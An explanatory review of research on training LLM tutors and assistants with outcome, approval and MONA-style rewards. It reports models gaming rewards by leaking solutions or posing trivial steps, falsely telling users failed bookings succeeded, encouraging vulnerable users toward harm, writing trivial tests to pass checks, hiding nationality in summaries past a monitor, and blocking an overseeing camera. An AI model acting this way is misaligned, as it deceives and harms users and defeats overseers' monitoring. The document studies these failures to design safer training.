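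### Tutors rewarded for the student's success

Whether a student can solve a problem is an outcome of teaching that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the result varies a lot with which problem the student gets and what help is still available.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, look one turn ahead. At each point in a mathematics lesson, they collect possible replies from a human tutor and three language models, and score each reply as

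score = λ · P(student's next answer is correct) + (1 − λ) · rubric score.

A model trained on tutoring dialogues predicts the student's answer. GPT-4o applies the rubric, which covers accuracy, useful hints, encouragement and not giving away the solution. The researchers set λ to 0.5 and trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. With the trained model, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its rubric score almost matched GPT-4o's.

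A tutor can also raise this score by asking easier questions. In one lesson, a student has to work out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o explained what half a dozen cost and asked for the total profit, which gave a predicted success rate of 0.59. The trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2, which gave 0.84. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but the first term of the score would keep rising as the steps became trivial, and only the rubric discourages this.

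The evaluation used the same student model as the training, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's quirks. Two university students who compared 50 sets of replies also ranked the trained tutor first on average, but their rankings barely agreed (correlation 0.06).

A reward for the whole lesson can make the problem worse. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 16 turns. The student then attempted the same problem several times with the conversation still in its context. The reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty λ if any LLM judge found that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly.

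| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Lessons that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, rewarding the later outcome tripled the rate of giving away solutions, because the student could copy them. The penalty largely stopped this but lowered the measured success. Some of the lost success was presumably copying, so the figures don't show how much the penalty reduced learning.

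Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the exam so that copying the answer would no longer help. The student gets a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. Every message from the tutor is hidden, so the student can use only what it wrote itself. If the student improves, the gain is

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before).

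A student who goes from 40% to 55%, for example, has a gain of 0.25. The reward is this gain, reduced if the tutor is long-winded. If the tutor says something false or hands over the solution, it gets a fixed penalty instead.

The new exam didn't by itself stop the tutor from giving away solutions. A tutor with 4 billion parameters gave away the solution in 61% of lessons when trained without the fixed penalty and in 31% when trained with it, yet the student's gains were almost equal, at 0.23 and 0.25. The simulated student improved about as much whether it worked out the solution or copied it into its own messages. Without the penalty, giving away the solution therefore neither raised nor lowered the tutor's reward, so training didn't eliminate it. People may differ from the simulated student, since research on learning suggests that they remember what they produce better than what they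 read.

Using a new problem in the exam did seem to improve the teaching in other ways. A separate scoring model rated the tutor's messages above those of human teachers 78% of the time, compared with 56% when the exam repeated the original problem. Similarly, *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) reports that when a language model coached another model through grid puzzles, its advice transferred much better if training had rewarded success on other puzzles. Both results support testing on new material, although Macina and colleagues trained each version of their tutor only once.

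Estimates of how often a tutor gives away answers also vary widely between studies. When the same researchers tested the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues released, it gave away the solution in 83% of lessons, far more than any penalised version had in the original tests.

Even this exam comes too soon to capture the benefits of some kinds of teaching. Training raised requests for the student to justify their reasoning from 9.0% to 21.8% of the largest tutor's moves, although the reward didn't explicitly include them. But the tutor stopped setting independent work altogether. The benefits of such work appear over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one. Scoring a single conversation thus discourages help that benefits the student in the next, much as scoring a single reply discourages clarifying questions.

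None of these three tutors taught real students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms that measured pupils' success on the next topic the same day. Pupils helped by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, succeeded 10.1 percentage points more often than those given fixed hints, with a plausible range of 4.6 to 15.4. Help from a human tutor raised success by 4.6 points, with a range that included zero. The trial shows that this outcome can be measured with real pupils, but the same day is still a short time over which to judge learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), reports little evidence on whether students can apply what they learned to new problems or remember it later.

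### Learning to influence the user

A tutor doesn't fully control a student's exam, but a model rewarded for the user's approval can raise its reward by changing the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Llama-3-8B, trained over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

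The model learned a different tactic in each setting:

- When users were tempted by drugs or violence and wanted support, it encouraged them.
- When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about doing something risky, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with even their most extreme views.

The researchers designed these users to reward such behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how common it would be in practice. More importantly, the model needed few such users to learn the behaviour. When only 2% of the users seeking emotional support were vulnerable, it learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. It treated everyone else properly, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

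Filtering the training data helped in some settings and made the behaviour subtler in others. After GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A judge looking only at that reply could mistake it for a considerate clarifying question.

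Later feedback would catch only the lie, because a traveller who reaches the airport without a ticket will withdraw their approval, but one who decides to stay at home may never learn that the booking failed.

Most of the harm in these results didn't depend on a long horizon. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over as many as ten steps didn't clearly increase the harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Only the setting with risky actions relied on a later event, in which the user did the risky thing, enjoyed it, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using approval as the reward. The claim that longer training horizons make manipulation worse rests mainly on the argument that more turns give a model more chances to change what the user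 believes or wants before the rating.

More recent evidence suggests that excessive flattery and agreement that adapts to the user exist outside these simulations. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Neither finding shows that a model learned to target vulnerable users, but a model would need personal information like that in the profiles to do so.

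### Optimising one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed keeping the horizon of training short while letting the judge look far ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of the situation that follows, r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]. MONA drops the second term and adds an overseer's prediction to the first:

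MONA reward = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of future benefit.

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to, and training never passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Under MONA, the overseer therefore judges each reply alone but considers its possible future effects, so training could still teach the model to ask clarifying questions.

MONA ignores real outcomes to prevent plans in which one step makes a later evaluation easier to fool. In the first experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An LLM judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all expected the same output, and programs that passed them but failed the researchers' hidden tests. Given the same scores for each step, a model trained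 with MONA did worse on its own tests and better on the hidden ones, because writing easy tests no longer increased its reward.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor checking for mentions of nationality didn't detect. The model didn't learn to do this when trained with MONA.

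A third result came from replacing the overseer's prediction with a simulation. A frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the summary's score. The hidden signals returned, because the summary could influence the frozen model too. CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward, which also relies on simulated conversations, could have the same problem. A reply could earn credit for steering the simulated user towards an easier goal or a more generous view of the result, unless the score checked the outcome against the user's original goal.

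The horizon can also be somewhere in between. In a small grid puzzle, a simulated agent could block the camera that watched it and then collect its reward twice. Longer horizons made this more likely, but when the overseer's predictions were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to solve the puzzle at all. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also describe a version that counts the next few rewards and relies on the overseer to estimate the rest. This resembles a short forward window followed by a judge's estimate of the remaining benefit.

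### Predictions against outcomes

MONA doesn't help when a single reply can win approval dishonestly. If the overseer prefers agreement, MONA will train the model to agree. Hindsight feedback is meant to fix this problem. Farquhar and colleagues accept that but argue that hindsight also rewards plans spread over several steps. For future systems that far surpass their overseers, they think it would be safer to use predictions instead and find other ways to catch dishonest single replies. They don't recommend MONA for current models, whose misbehaviour people can still usually detect and correct.

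| Score based on | What it helps prevent | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The user's later approval | Advice the user comes to regret | Protection against false beliefs that last |
| A measured result, such as an exam | Pleasing replies that achieve nothing | Benefits the exam doesn't measure |
| A simulated result | Exploiting anything the simulation leaves out | Accuracy where the simulation is wrong |
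| An overseer's prediction | Multi-step plans the overseer doesn't understand | Good replies whose benefit the overseer can't foresee |

The last entry is a serious drawback for clarifying questions. If annotators undervalue questions because they are bad at imagining the later turns, asking them to predict future benefit may reproduce the bias. MONA would also miss good strategies that surprise experts. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Training on measured results can reward such a move even if nobody understands it, but it can just as easily reward an unexpected way of cheating.

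Much therefore depends on whether the model can influence the measurement. In the tutoring experiment with hidden messages, the researchers chose the exam and measured the student's starting level before the lesson, so the tutor could not make the exam easier or make the student look worse at the start. That makes rewarding the tutor over a long horizon fairly safe, at least for what the exam covers. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, there is no such exam, and the conversation can change the opinion that the user's later rating would record. Even an imperfect overseer is a better judge than the user in that case.

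Such an overseer could still learn from evidence. Before scoring hints, for example, they could study classroom trials to find out how much hints usually help. But if they also adjusted their scores after every round to match the trained model's own results, the model would again benefit from influencing those results, which would weaken MONA's protection.
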